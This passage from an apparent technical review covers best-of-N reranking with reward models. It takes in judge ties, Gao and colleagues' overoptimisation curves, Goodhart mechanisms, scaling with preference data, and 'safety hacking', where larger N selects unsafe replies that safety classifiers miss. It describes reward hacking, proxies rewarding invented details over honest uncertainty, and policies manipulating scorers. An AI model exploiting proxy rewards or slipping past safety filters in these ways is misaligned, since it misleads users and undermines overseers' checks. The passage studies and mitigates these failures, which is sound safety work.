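Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini have similar overall correlations and similar recoveries, so the overall correlation can still help rank judges. But it overstates how well every judge selects replies, especially when some comparisons are easy. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful fifth reply to each prompt in the main test, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, though the judge was no better at separating the four serious candidates.

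Ties cause some of the loss. The judge in the main test used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of pairs of candidates for the same prompt got identical ones. When candidates tie for first place, the choice between them is random. In Landesberg's example, four candidates have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If all four tie, the expected quality is 0.74, the same as with no judge. If only the best two tie for first, it rises to 0.80, which is 37% recovery. The main problem was that the judge gave the same few scores to most of the candidates for a prompt, not that it had too few scores available. In a simulation, rounding continuous scores to 20 levels cut recovery only from 58% to 55%.

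Results conflict on whether it helps to ask the judge which of two replies is better. On 7,000 pairs, pairwise judging cut ties from 60% to 4% and raised recovery from 21% to 61%. In a stricter test with four candidates and all six pairwise comparisons, recovery fell from 26% to 12% for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts and from 80% to 69% for GPT-5 on 40 prompts. The comparisons also used at least twice as many tokens. Scoring each candidate five times and averaging reduced ties for first place from 99% of prompts to 29%, but raised the judge's accuracy only from 48% to 51%.

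The 21.0% figure should be treated with caution. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, describe what appears to be the same data, with reference scores from GPT-5 rather than people. Landesberg also names GPT-5 as the judge, and does not explain why recovery was 21% in the main test but 80% in the 40-prompt pilot. The main test also mixed replies from different models. Recovery was only 2% in a trial closer to ordinary best-of-N, with four draws from one model, but that trial had just 24 prompts. The argument about within-prompt ranking doesn't depend on these numbers, because it follows from how selection works.

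This problem probably affects preference models like those in Sparrow, WebGPT and GopherCite less. They are trained to compare replies to the same prompt, which is what selection requires, and their scores are continuous, so exact ties should be rare. They can still rank close candidates badly, and a high overall correlation would not reveal this.

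## Measuring over-optimisation with a model in place of human judges, 2022 and 2026

People judged the answers that WebGPT and GopherCite selected from up to 64 candidates, and with few exceptions more candidates still helped. Finding the point where adding candidates starts to make answers worse requires a much larger N and thousands of human comparisons, because the differences are small. In 2022, Gao and colleagues avoided that expense by using a large reward model in place of human raters.

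### The gold model and the proxies

Their gold model has 6 billion parameters and comes from InstructGPT, an OpenAI project that trained GPT-3 to follow instructions. Its score for a reply counts as the reply's true quality. The experiment has four steps:

1. A policy, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, writes pairs of replies to the same prompts.
2. The gold model scores both replies in each pair, and the team labels the higher-scoring one as preferred.
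3. A proxy model with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters learns from 90,000 of these comparisons. Another 10,000 serve as a test set.
4. The proxy picks the best of N new replies, and the gold model scores the pick.

In practice, a developer could do every step except the fourth. Nobody could look up the true quality of each winning reply with Sparrow, whereas scoring one with a gold model takes very little compute. The team could therefore draw thousands of replies per prompt and estimate the whole curve from one pool, as in WebGPT. They shifted the scores so that a single reply from the policy averages zero, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1.

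One prompt in the experiment is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 candidates, a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge". From 100, it picked a muddled reply about a tornado, and the proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90 while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. From 30,000, it picked a reply about potholes with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Most people would presumably prefer the sponge, so the gold model's scores also differ from human preferences. The experiment therefore measures how far the proxy departs from the gold model, not from human judges.

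### A curve that rises and then falls

Individual prompts jump around like this, but the average over many prompts follows a smooth curve. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence, with the divergence taken from the usual upper-bound formula, $\log N - (N-1)/N$. The average gold gain from best-of-N is then close to

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the rate of gain at the start, and $\beta$ sets how quickly further selection eats into it. The slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, which is zero at

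$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}$$

The gain peaks at $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. (A caption in the paper gives the maximum gold score as $\alpha/(2\beta)$, but that is the value of $d$ at the peak.) The gain returns to zero at $d = \alpha/\beta$, twice as far out as the peak.

Two invented cases show what this means for N. Both have $\alpha = 1$, and they differ only in $\beta$.

| N | d | Gain if β = 0.2 | Gain if β = 0.4 |
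|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 8 | 1.10 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| 12 | 1.25 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| 64 | 1.78 | 1.15 | 0.51 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 0.00 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 | −0.84 |

With $\beta = 0.2$, the gain peaks at $d = 2.5$, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 candidates. Eight candidates already give 69% of the peak gain, and 64 give 92%. Going past the peak does little harm in this case, since 60,000 candidates do about as well as 79.

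Doubling $\beta$ halves the height of the peak and moves it to about 12 candidates. The gain is gone by 1,400 candidates, and at 60,000 the selected reply is 0.84 standard deviations worse than a random one. The two cases differ by only 0.04 at N = 2, and both curves are still rising at N = 8, so a developer who tests only small values of N would have trouble telling which case applies.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula by trying several and keeping one that fitted, without deriving it. They settled on it when their data stopped at N = 1,000, or about 6 nats. To test it, they then ran a new experiment up to N = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new gold scores well. The proxy scores kept rising, roughly in line with $d$, but no simple formula fitted them well enough to extrapolate.

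In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reproduced the rise and fall seen in OpenAI's models with openly available ones. They used a 7-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of up to 1.3 billion parameters and up to 12,500 candidates per prompt. The gold model in the original design never contradicts itself, which is unrealistic because human raters typically agree on only 60% to 75% of comparisons, so in some runs they reversed a quarter of the labels.

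### Why gains shrink, and why they reverse

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four mechanisms behind it, following a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. Two of these mechanisms matter most for best-of-N.

Regressional Goodhart is the effect of selecting on noise. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone gets players who are better than average, but not as good as their height suggests, because height is only part of what makes a good player. Suppose a candidate's proxy score is its gold score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both with mean zero. If both are normally distributed, the expected gold score of a candidate with proxy score $s$ is

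$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = s] = s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

This is the ordinary regression line of $X$ on $X + Z$, since the covariance of $X$ and $X + Z$ is $\mathrm{Var}(X)$. Gao and colleagues show that it also holds approximately for noise that is bounded and very small. If the noise varies as much as quality does, the expected lead in gold score is half the lead in proxy score. With a standard deviation of 1 for both noise and quality, the best of eight candidates has an expected proxy score of 2.01 and an expected gold score of 1.01. For the best of 64, the figures are 3.31 and 1.66.

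*Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to correct for, because Bayes' rule gives the right adjustment. The adjustment has limited use in reranking because it doesn't always change which candidate wins. For example, halving the scores of all the candidates for a prompt predicts the winner's quality more accurately, which helps a system decide whether to answer at all, but leaves the ranking the same.

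Under this formula, the expected gold score always rises with the proxy score, so noise of this kind can flatten the curve but can't turn it downwards. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which selection reaches replies unlike those the proxy was trained on. In their example, longer answers were nearly always better in the training data, so the proxy may reward length itself, even in answers that are far too long. Best-of-N can reach such unfamiliar replies even though it draws every candidate from the policy, because the winner among 60,000 candidates is very unusual, and the ordinary pairs used to train the proxy will include few replies like it.

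On this reading, $\alpha$ reflects how much of the gain is lost to noise, and $\beta$ reflects how badly the proxy fails on unfamiliar replies. When a reader questioned this division, Gao and colleagues replied that noise satisfying the formula's assumptions can be separated cleanly, but that the rest is "a bit blurry".

Noise that isn't normally distributed is another possible cause of a fall. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normal errors weaken a proxy only slightly, whereas errors with a thicker power-law tail than quality can make the correlation negative among the top scores. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if errors are independent of quality and heavy-tailed enough, selection by a proxy-score threshold ends up no better than random choice as the threshold rises. Intuitively, an enormous score then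 nearly always comes from one enormous error, so it carries almost no information about quality. If the errors instead have very light tails and quality has no upper limit, average quality keeps growing as the threshold rises.

Heavy tails don't look like the main explanation. Kwa and colleagues used Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, to score 16,000 short texts from Llama 7B-chat, and the scores were roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences that Starling overrates. The best one scored 2.24, against a typical score of 0.33, but Llama would write it with a probability of around $e^{-1340}$, so best-of-N would not find it at any feasible N. The proof also predicts that the gain returns to zero but no lower, whereas Gao's curve falls below zero. Still, light-tailed scores don't guarantee light-tailed errors, and Kwa and colleagues think that errors in real reward models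 probably depend on quality.

Manheim and Garrabrant's other two mechanisms play a smaller part. Causal Goodhart occurs when a feature such as length correlates with quality but doesn't cause it, and in these experiments it would look much like noise. Adversarial Goodhart occurs when the policy actively manipulates the scorer. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this and warned that the curves might break down once models could. Policies in 2026 are far more capable, so this warning matters more now.

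### Larger proxies, more data and larger policies

A larger proxy helps because $\beta$ falls smoothly as the number of parameters grows, roughly with the logarithm of that number. In the invented example, halving $\beta$ doubled the peak gain and moved the peak from about 12 candidates to about 1,400, so a modest improvement in the proxy can greatly change the sensible N.

More comparisons also helped, but only past a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Guessing gives a test loss of 0.693, and training on 2,000 comparisons lowered this only to 0.686, averaged over proxy sizes. Going through the same 2,000 four times gave 0.684 and no improvement in gold score, while 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655 and much better selection, so the improvement came from the new comparisons rather than the extra training steps. Gao and colleagues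 were surprised that larger proxies had about the same threshold as small ones, and say that other results inside OpenAI contradict this.

They also suspected that two proxies with the same test loss would hold up equally well under selection, regardless of how each had reached that loss, and found weak evidence for this. If so, test loss would be a convenient guide because it is easy to measure. But like other accuracy tests on ordinary replies, it can miss errors on the replies that the proxy scores highest.

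The policy's size had little effect on over-optimisation. When the team replaced the 1.2-billion-parameter policy with one of 6 billion, the replies were better from the start and selection improved them less. However, the divergence at which the gold score peaked and the gap between proxy and gold scores were both almost unchanged. This finding rests on only two policy sizes, though the result was similar with a much larger proxy.

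### Reinforcement learning against the same proxies

For reinforcement learning, the curve that fitted best was

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite. Elsewhere its curve bends more gently than the best-of-N curve. As divergence grows, reinforcement learning improves replies more slowly than best-of-N does, and it also over-optimises more slowly. OpenAI had earlier reported that in tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning typically reached a divergence of about 10 nats before true quality began to fall.

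That doesn't make reinforcement learning safer, because training can change a policy in ways unrelated to reward, such as its choice between two equally good phrasings. These changes increase the KL divergence without changing the proxy or gold score. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much two different methods optimise. When they plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy score for the same gain in gold score, but it eventually reached a higher peak gold score.

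In the team's experiments, adding a KL penalty to the reward raised the proxy score at a given divergence but didn't change the gold score, so stopping training early would have done as well. The team warns that this finding may depend on the training settings.

A newer comparison also finds that the total amount of optimisation matters more than the method. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) used proxies and policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters, with the average of two 8-billion-parameter reward models as the gold score. They calculated the share of the proxy gain that the gold score did not match. At 4 nats, this share ranged from 24% to 37% for best-of-N across four pairings of policy and proxy, and was lower for reinforcement learning in three of them. Reinforcement learning then continued to between 112 and 261 nats, far beyond what best-of-N can reach,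 and its share ended at 41% to 66%. Gold scores levelled off over these runs instead of collapsing, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the KL penalty.

### How the peak grows with the number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues found that more data helps, but they found no simple formula for how much. A September 2026 experiment produced one. Its gold model has 70 billion parameters, and its proxies are versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The researchers drew 8,192 replies to each of 128 new prompts and recorded each proxy's highest average gold gain at any N up to 8,192, or about 8 nats. This peak gain grew linearly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of training comparisons.

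That is very slow growth. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 and $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 1.4.

The formula comes from a simplified model of the problem. Imagine a stock of possible replies whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A policy sees the results of $M$ comparisons between them. When it has to answer, each reply is available with probability $p$, and the policy may move at most $K$ nats from a starting policy that knows nothing about rewards. However cleverly it uses the comparisons, its average gain over $\mu$ is at most

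$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The proof bounds the gain twice, once by the divergence and once by the data.

For the divergence, a standard inequality states that the average of any function $f$ under a new distribution is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of $e^f$ under the old one. Take $f$ to be $t$ times a reply's reward above the mean, for some positive number $t$. Under the old policy, the average of $e^f$ is at most $e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$, so after dividing by $t$,

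$$\text{gain} \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Mroueh derived the same limit for any method of improving a policy.

For the data, note that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different replies. The labels carry no information about any other reply, so the policy can expect only $\mu$ from those. Its gain can't exceed the expected value of $Z$, the best reward above the mean among the compared replies that happen to be available, or zero if none beats the mean. On average at most $2pM$ of them are available. The average of $e^{tZ}$ is no larger than the sum of the separate averages for these replies plus 1, which gives

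$$\mathbb{E}[e^{tZ}] \le (1 + 2pM)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$$

Taking logarithms, dividing by $t$ and again choosing the best $t$ gives $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1 + 2pM)}$. Both limits apply, so the smaller one counts.

The paper also shows that a policy can get reasonably close to this ceiling. The method uses all the comparisons on about $\sqrt{2M}$ replies, which is few enough to compare every pair and rank them all. The policy then picks the top-ranked reply from a random group of available ones, whose size is set by the divergence budget. When data is the limiting factor, $p$ is fixed and $M$ is very large, this achieves about 71% of the ceiling. The loss arises because the logarithm of a square root is half the logarithm of the number.

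### How well √log M fits

To test the formula, the researchers fitted $a + b f(M)$, with four choices of $f$, to the peak gains of ten versions of each proxy, trained on increasing amounts of data. The labels were exact in some runs, while in others the researchers drew them at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, which reversed 33.6% of them. The table gives the best-of-N $R^2$ for each fit, which is the share of the variation in peak gain that the fit accounts for.

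| Proxy | Labels | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | exact | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion | noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

With exact labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ also reached 0.989 for the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy and 0.972 for the 4-billion-parameter one. Results were nearly the same when the researchers replaced best-of-N with a smoother method that weights each reply by the exponential of a multiple of its proxy score.

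The data rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, but the evidence for $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$ is much weaker. With the smallest proxy and noisy labels, $\log M$ fits slightly better, by 0.954 to 0.951 for best-of-N and by 0.949 to 0.947 for the smoother method, but neither difference is statistically significant. With the same proxy and exact labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fits slightly better, but again not significantly. Its advantage is significant only for the two larger proxies with exact labels. The researchers suggest that noisy labels need more data before the pattern becomes clear, which agrees with their theory.

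Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the two curves have almost the same shape when the constants $a$ and $b$ are free to vary, so no fit over that range could distinguish them well. They would differ more with more data. Going from 300,000 to 30 million comparisons would add 59% of the improvement from the first range under $\sqrt{\log M}$ and 74% under $\log M$.

Each training prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so the number of prompts grew with $M$, from 2 to 1,000. The gain from more comparisons is therefore also a gain from more varied prompts, and 300,000 comparisons spread over 300,000 prompts might have produced better proxies. The number of training steps also grew with $M$. Each weight update used 600 comparisons, so the proxy with the least data had a single update. Gao and colleagues separated data from training steps by repeating the same comparisons, which this experiment did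 not do.

The theory is also further from the experiment than the good fit suggests. It assumes that comparisons give no information about replies outside them. Taken literally, this would rule out any gain on the 128 test prompts, which were all new. A real proxy generalises from one reply to others like it, which the theory does not account for. The gold scores were also not normally distributed. On the four prompts that the researchers examined closely, the scores had a longer tail towards bad replies than towards good ones. The formula's close fit is therefore somewhat surprising, and it seems safer to treat the formula as a good description than as an explanation.

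### What the curves imply for choosing N

The bound depends on $N$ only through $K$, which is about $\log N - 1$ when $N$ is large. Extra candidates raise the ceiling until $K$ reaches $\log(1 + 2pM)$, at around $N = e(1 + 2pM)$. Beyond that, only more comparisons can raise it. If $p$ is 0.01, the ceiling with 5,000 comparisons stops rising at about 270 candidates, where it is 3.0 standard deviations. With 50,000 comparisons, about 2,700 candidates could be useful, and the ceiling is 22% higher, at 3.7 standard deviations.

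Nobody knows $p$ for a real dialogue system, so a developer can't calculate N this way. The bound is also only an upper limit, and it stays flat past that N, whereas a real proxy can make replies worse. In real systems, too, N and the amount of preference data should grow together, so a value of N that worked for one preference model may be too large for another trained on less data.

The shape of Gao's curve gives a reason to stop well before the peak. Rearranging the formula shows that the share of the peak gain achieved at distance $d$ is

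$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{d}{d^*}\right)^2$$

Going half the distance to the peak yields 75% of the gain, and going 68% of the distance yields 90%. Reaching 90% takes about 50 candidates in the invented case with its peak near 1,400, and about five where the peak is near 12. Stopping early also leaves some margin if the scorer is worse than its developers believe.

Measurements on recent models suggest that the gold score does not necessarily peak before N = 8, the value used in Sparrow, or even N = 64. Wang and colleagues drew 256 replies to each of 1,000 prompts and saw no fall in gold score at any N, even though their proxies were small. At N = 64, more training data reduced the share of the proxy gain that was missing from the gold score, from 42% with 5,000 comparisons to 25% with 20,000 and 17% with 80,000. Ordinary noise may explain most of this shortfall. Two of their proxies correlated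 at about 0.71 with the gold score, and with normal errors such a proxy would lose 29% of its gain, measured in standard deviations. This estimate is rough because 0.71 is not a within-prompt correlation.

An average that keeps rising can hide systematic errors. Wang and colleagues asked their models about 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that don't exist. The Qwen-based proxy scored replies with invented details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations higher than replies admitting that the model couldn't verify the item, while the gold models scored them 0.80 to 1.12 lower. If a user asks about a law that was never passed and one of eight candidate replies admits that the model doesn't know it, the proxy will tend to pick one of the others. Such questions are rare in ordinary test sets, so they hardly affect the curve.

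The gold models may share some of these faults with the proxies. Gao and colleagues distinguish three gaps between a score and what people want: the scorer is less reliable on unfamiliar replies, it doesn't capture its training labels perfectly, and the labels don't fully capture what people intend. A gold model measures the first two but not the third, which includes replies that merely look good to a rater. They think this third gap plausibly contains most of the difficulty. If a gold model and a proxy both score a confident falsehood too highly, the experiment counts it as a real improvement. The measured peak could then come at a larger N than the one where people would start to notice worse replies.

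All these experiments also select with a single preference-style score, whereas errors in Sparrow's combined score can come from the preference model, the rule model or both. A gold score for overall quality can't show where the errors come from. It can keep rising with N while a growing share of the selected replies gives forbidden medical advice, as long as the other replies improve enough to make up for it.

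## Selection under a safety limit: larger N finds violations the rule model misses

The experiments with gold models select replies using a single score. With a rule model, the choice also depends on which replies that model filters out. It removes the violations it detects, so any that remain are ones it missed. The preference model then selects whichever remaining reply it scores highest. If missed violations tend to score higher than compliant replies, a larger N makes it more likely that the selected reply breaks a rule.

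### A rule model that misses one violation in ten

Suppose a system filters its candidates and then ranks them, as LaMDA does. On one hostile prompt, half of the policy's replies break a rule. The rule model passes all the compliant replies and 10% of the violations. Out of 100 candidates, it passes 50 compliant replies and 5 violations, so 9% of the replies that pass break the rule.

The chance that the selected reply breaks the rule depends on how highly the preference model scores the violations that the rule model misses. The table gives this chance, excluding batches in which no reply passes the rule model. Except in the last column, preference scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

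| N | Violations score 1 lower on average | Same scores | Violations score 1 higher on average | Violations always score higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 8 | 3% | 9% | 19% | 34% |
| 64 | 0.8% | 9% | 39% | 96% |
| 512 | 0.4% | 9% | 58% | 100% |

If violations score lower, extra candidates make the system safer. If they score 1 higher on average, the chance doubles by N = 8 and quadruples by N = 64, although the rule model is exactly as accurate as before. In that case, the share of violations among passing replies with preference score $t$ (measured from the compliant average) is

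$$\frac{1}{1 + 10\,e^{1/2 - t}}$$

The share of passing replies that are violations is 6% at $t = 0$, 31% at $t = 2$ and 55% at $t = 3$. A larger N moves the winner towards higher $t$, where this share is larger.

The filter is still well worth having. Without it, 81% of the replies selected from eight would break the rule in the same case.

A miss rate of 10% may be optimistic. *RealGuard* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3-8B, a safety classifier from Meta, caught 54% of harmful responses across several benchmarks. With a 46% miss rate, 32% of the passing replies in the example would break the rule before the preference model ranked them.

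### Prompts on which almost every candidate fails

Extra candidates can increase violations even when preference is unrelated to compliance. Suppose 99% of the replies to a prompt break a rule and the rule model again misses 10% of them. About 11% of candidates pass, and 91% of those are violations. With one candidate, usually nothing passes and the system shows a prewritten refusal, so the user sees a violation only 10% of the time. With eight, at least one passes 60% of the time, so the user sees fewer refusals but sees a violation 55% of the time.

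Research on mathematics and code describes the same effect. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) shows that a model's answer that first passes an imperfect checker after many attempts is more likely to be wrong than one that passes early. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, point out that resampling until an answer passes can't reduce the chance that a passing answer is wrong. When they penalized wrong answers, the best number of attempts on coding tasks was often under 10.

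### Do violations score higher on preference?

Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a preference model trained on comparisons for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The model gave significantly lower scores to replies that people had labelled harmful in a separate set of adversarial dialogues. A preference model like this works as a second, weaker safety filter.

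However, the same model made three confident mistakes on a small evaluation set, each time scoring a polished but misleading answer above an admission of ignorance. How well a violation scores therefore depends on the rule it breaks. A threat probably scores badly with most preference models, while a confident falsehood or a well-sourced dosage may score very well.

### Safety hacking: definition and main theorem

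Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) analysed this failure mathematically in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*. They define *safety hacking* as selecting a reply that passes the learned safety filter but violates the true safety criterion, which excludes cases where the system declines to answer.

The analysis holds the prompt fixed and assumes that the N candidates are independent draws from one policy. It also assumes that each reply is either safe or unsafe, and that the system filters the candidates once and then picks the remaining reply with the highest preference score. It doesn't cover methods that use the scores to steer generation, such as tree search.

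Let $\Psi_A(t)$ be the probability that a single draw is safe, passes the filter and has a preference score above $t$. Let $\Psi_B(t)$ be the same probability for an unsafe reply. For any $t$, the chance of safety hacking is at least

$$\big(1 - \Psi_A(t)\big)^N - \big(1 - \Psi_A(t) - \Psi_B(t)\big)^N$$

This is the chance that at least one unsafe passing reply scores above $t$ and no safe passing reply does. An unsafe reply must win in that case, so this is a lower bound on the chance that one is selected. A similar argument gives an upper bound. In the worked example where violations score 1 higher and N = 64, the best choices of $t$ give a lower bound of 20% and an upper bound of 65%, and the exact value is 39%.

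The main theorem concerns what happens as N grows. Suppose one can raise the threshold along with N, to $t_N$, so that

$$N\,\Psi_A(t_N) \to 0 \quad \text{and} \quad N\,\Psi_B(t_N) \to \infty$$

These are the expected numbers of safe and unsafe passing candidates above the threshold. By the theorem, the chance of safety hacking then approaches 1, because the first term of the lower bound tends to 1 and the second to 0.

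The condition holds in the worked example when violations score 1 higher, so that column would eventually reach 100%, though it is only 58% at N = 512. It also holds if both groups have the same average but the preference model's errors are normally distributed and vary more for unsafe replies. The highest scores then come mostly from unsafe replies that the model overrates.

Good average accuracy in the scoring models does not prevent safety hacking. Wachi and colleagues give an example with two possible replies, one of which is unsafe and occurs with probability $\varepsilon$. The filter passes both, and the unsafe one scores slightly higher, so it is selected whenever it appears among the candidates. The chance of safety hacking is therefore $1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^N$, even though the average errors of both scoring models shrink towards zero with $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1%,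 about 3,000 candidates make safety hacking 95% likely. With eight candidates the chance is 0.8%, so the theorem is much more worrying for large N than for small N.

### Limiting how hard the system selects

The proposed remedy limits how far selection can move from a random choice among the replies that pass. Let $\kappa$ be the share of passing replies that are unsafe, and let $C$ measure concentration: the average of the squared ratio between a reply's probability after selection and its probability under random choice. Random choice has $C = 1$. For any selection method, the chance of safety hacking is at most

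$$\kappa + \sqrt{(C - 1)\,\kappa\,(1 - \kappa)}$$

If all N candidates pass and no scores tie, ordinary best-of-N has $C = N^2/(2N - 1)$, which is 4.3 for N = 8 and 32 for N = 64. The bound therefore becomes useless as N grows.

Constrained pessimistic sampling (cPes) keeps $C$ below a fixed limit for every N. It filters the candidates, clips their preference scores to a fixed range, and draws one of the $m$ passing replies at random with probabilities

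$$p_i = \frac{1}{m} \max\left(0,\ \frac{r_i - \lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

$\beta$ controls how cautious the selection is, and the algorithm sets $\lambda$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the savings example, candidates A, B and C had preference scores of +1.0, +0.2 and −0.5. Suppose the rule model misses A's financial advice and all three pass. Best-of-N always picks A. With $\beta = 1$, cPes picks A 59% of the time, B 32% and C 9%. With $\beta = 0.2$, cPes also picks A every time.

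The guarantee is weak in practice. With $\kappa$ at 9% and $C$ at 2, it only limits safety hacking to below 38%. The method also can't identify which replies are missed violations, so it lowers the preference score somewhat on every prompt to reduce a risk present on only a few.

### Simulated and real language-model tests

In a simulation, 39% of candidates were safe and passed the filter, 1% were unsafe and passed, and the filter rejected the rest. Unsafe replies had lower true quality, but the preference model's errors were five times as large on them as on safe replies. Safety hacking rose from 2.3% at N = 1 to 99.96% at N = 8,192. When Wachi and colleagues made the errors equally large for both groups, safety hacking fell to zero by N = 32. With $\beta = 1$, cPes kept safety hacking between 1.5% and 2.4% across the range of N.

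With the same settings, about 2% of selected replies would be unsafe at N = 8, no more than with a single candidate. Most unsafe replies score too low to be selected, and eight candidates seldom include one that the preference model overrates enough to rank first.

The language-model experiment used 714 harmful requests from public test sets. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, wrote 256 replies to each. Llama Guard passed only the replies it rated at least 95% likely to be safe, and a reward model ranked those. A separate classifier from HarmBench, one of the test sets, served as a proxy for the true safety criterion.

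The table splits the rate at N = 256 into cases where every reply that passed was unsafe and cases where safe replies also passed but an unsafe one outscored them.

| Filter | Ranking model | Unsafe at N = 1 | Unsafe at N = 256 | No safe reply passed | Safe replies outscored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Llama Guard | Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |
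| ShieldGemma | Beaver | 12.1% | 14.8% | 1.0% | 13.8% |

With Llama Guard, changing only the ranking model turned a rise into a fall. Beaver comes from Safe-RLHF, which scores helpfulness and harm with separate models. On a harmful request, a helpfulness model would tend to score the reply that complies higher. Skywork is a general preference model and may penalise some of the harm. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

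With Skywork at N = 256, cPes selected unsafe replies more often than ordinary best-of-N did (8.7% of the time, against 6.8%), because weakening the ranking also reduced how strongly it favored safe replies.

All these rates exclude prompts on which no reply passed the filter. ShieldGemma, a filter from Google, rejected the only candidate on 14.2% of prompts at N = 1, but rejected every candidate on only 1.3% at N = 256. The share of all prompts that received an unsafe reply therefore rose from 10.4% to 14.6%, a larger increase than the table shows.

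Even with Beaver, 256 candidates raised the unsafe rate by only a few percentage points, far less than the theorem's limit of 100%. The HarmBench classifier makes mistakes, and no human checked its labels, so the size of the rise is less certain than the contrast between the two ranking models.

### Robot actions: accepted and missed unsafe choices

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) tests the same idea on robot actions instead of replies. In 60 simulated tasks, a robot arm must move objects without hitting obstacles or human hands. A fixed policy proposes N short sequences of movements. A physics simulator, which serves as the verifier, predicts the result of each sequence and scores it for safety and progress, weighted equally. The robot carries out the highest-scoring sequence for five steps, and then the process repeats.

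The team tested N from 1 to 75, with ten runs per task, and put deliberate errors into the verifier. One version added random noise, with a standard deviation of 10 cm, to predicted object positions. The other two made the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly. The team then ran the chosen action in the accurate simulator to check whether it was safe.

This let Khattar and colleagues separate two kinds of unsafe choice:

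- In an *accepted* unsafe choice, the verifier predicts the violation, but the action's progress score outweighs the penalty. This can happen even with a perfect verifier, and changing the weights can prevent it.
- In a *missed* unsafe choice, the verifier predicts no violation, and the action causes one. No rule based only on the verifier's predictions can filter it out.

Sparrow's formula can select a reply with either an accepted or a missed violation. A reply that breaks a rule can win on preference despite a rule score of 0.05, in which case the violation is accepted. If the rule model scores the same reply 0.98, the violation is missed.

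To isolate missed choices, the team used safety-first selection, which discards every action with a predicted violation and then picks the remaining action with the most predicted progress. They applied it to saved decisions from 40 of the tasks, using the first 5, 10, 30, 50 or all 75 candidates. With noisy positions, the number of decisions with a missed unsafe action rose from 95 at N = 5 to 161 at N = 75.

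At N = 5, no candidate looked safe in 268 decisions, and the team left those out of the count. At N = 75, every decision had a candidate that looked safe. Some of the 66 additional unsafe actions may therefore come from the decisions excluded at N = 5, as with the replaced refusals in the dialogue example. We can't tell from the counts how much of the rise came from those decisions and how much from stronger selection.

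Missed unsafe choices also rose with N under the other two errors, from 17 to 50 when the simulated arm responded too weakly and from 16 to 42 when it responded too strongly. These counts come from separate runs with the ordinary weighted score.

More candidates still helped slightly overall. Averaged over all 60 tasks and the three errors, violations fell between N = 1 and N = 75, and the robot completed more tasks safely:

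| | N = 1 | N = 75, imperfect verifier | N = 75, perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a violation | 10.3% | 9.1% | 4.5% |
| Tasks completed safely | 43.8% | 47.0% | 49.8% |

The imperfect verifiers achieved about a fifth of the possible reduction in violations and half of the possible gain in safe completion. The number of unsafe choices a verifier misses can increase while total violations fall, because the verifier also steers the robot away from many dangers it predicts correctly.

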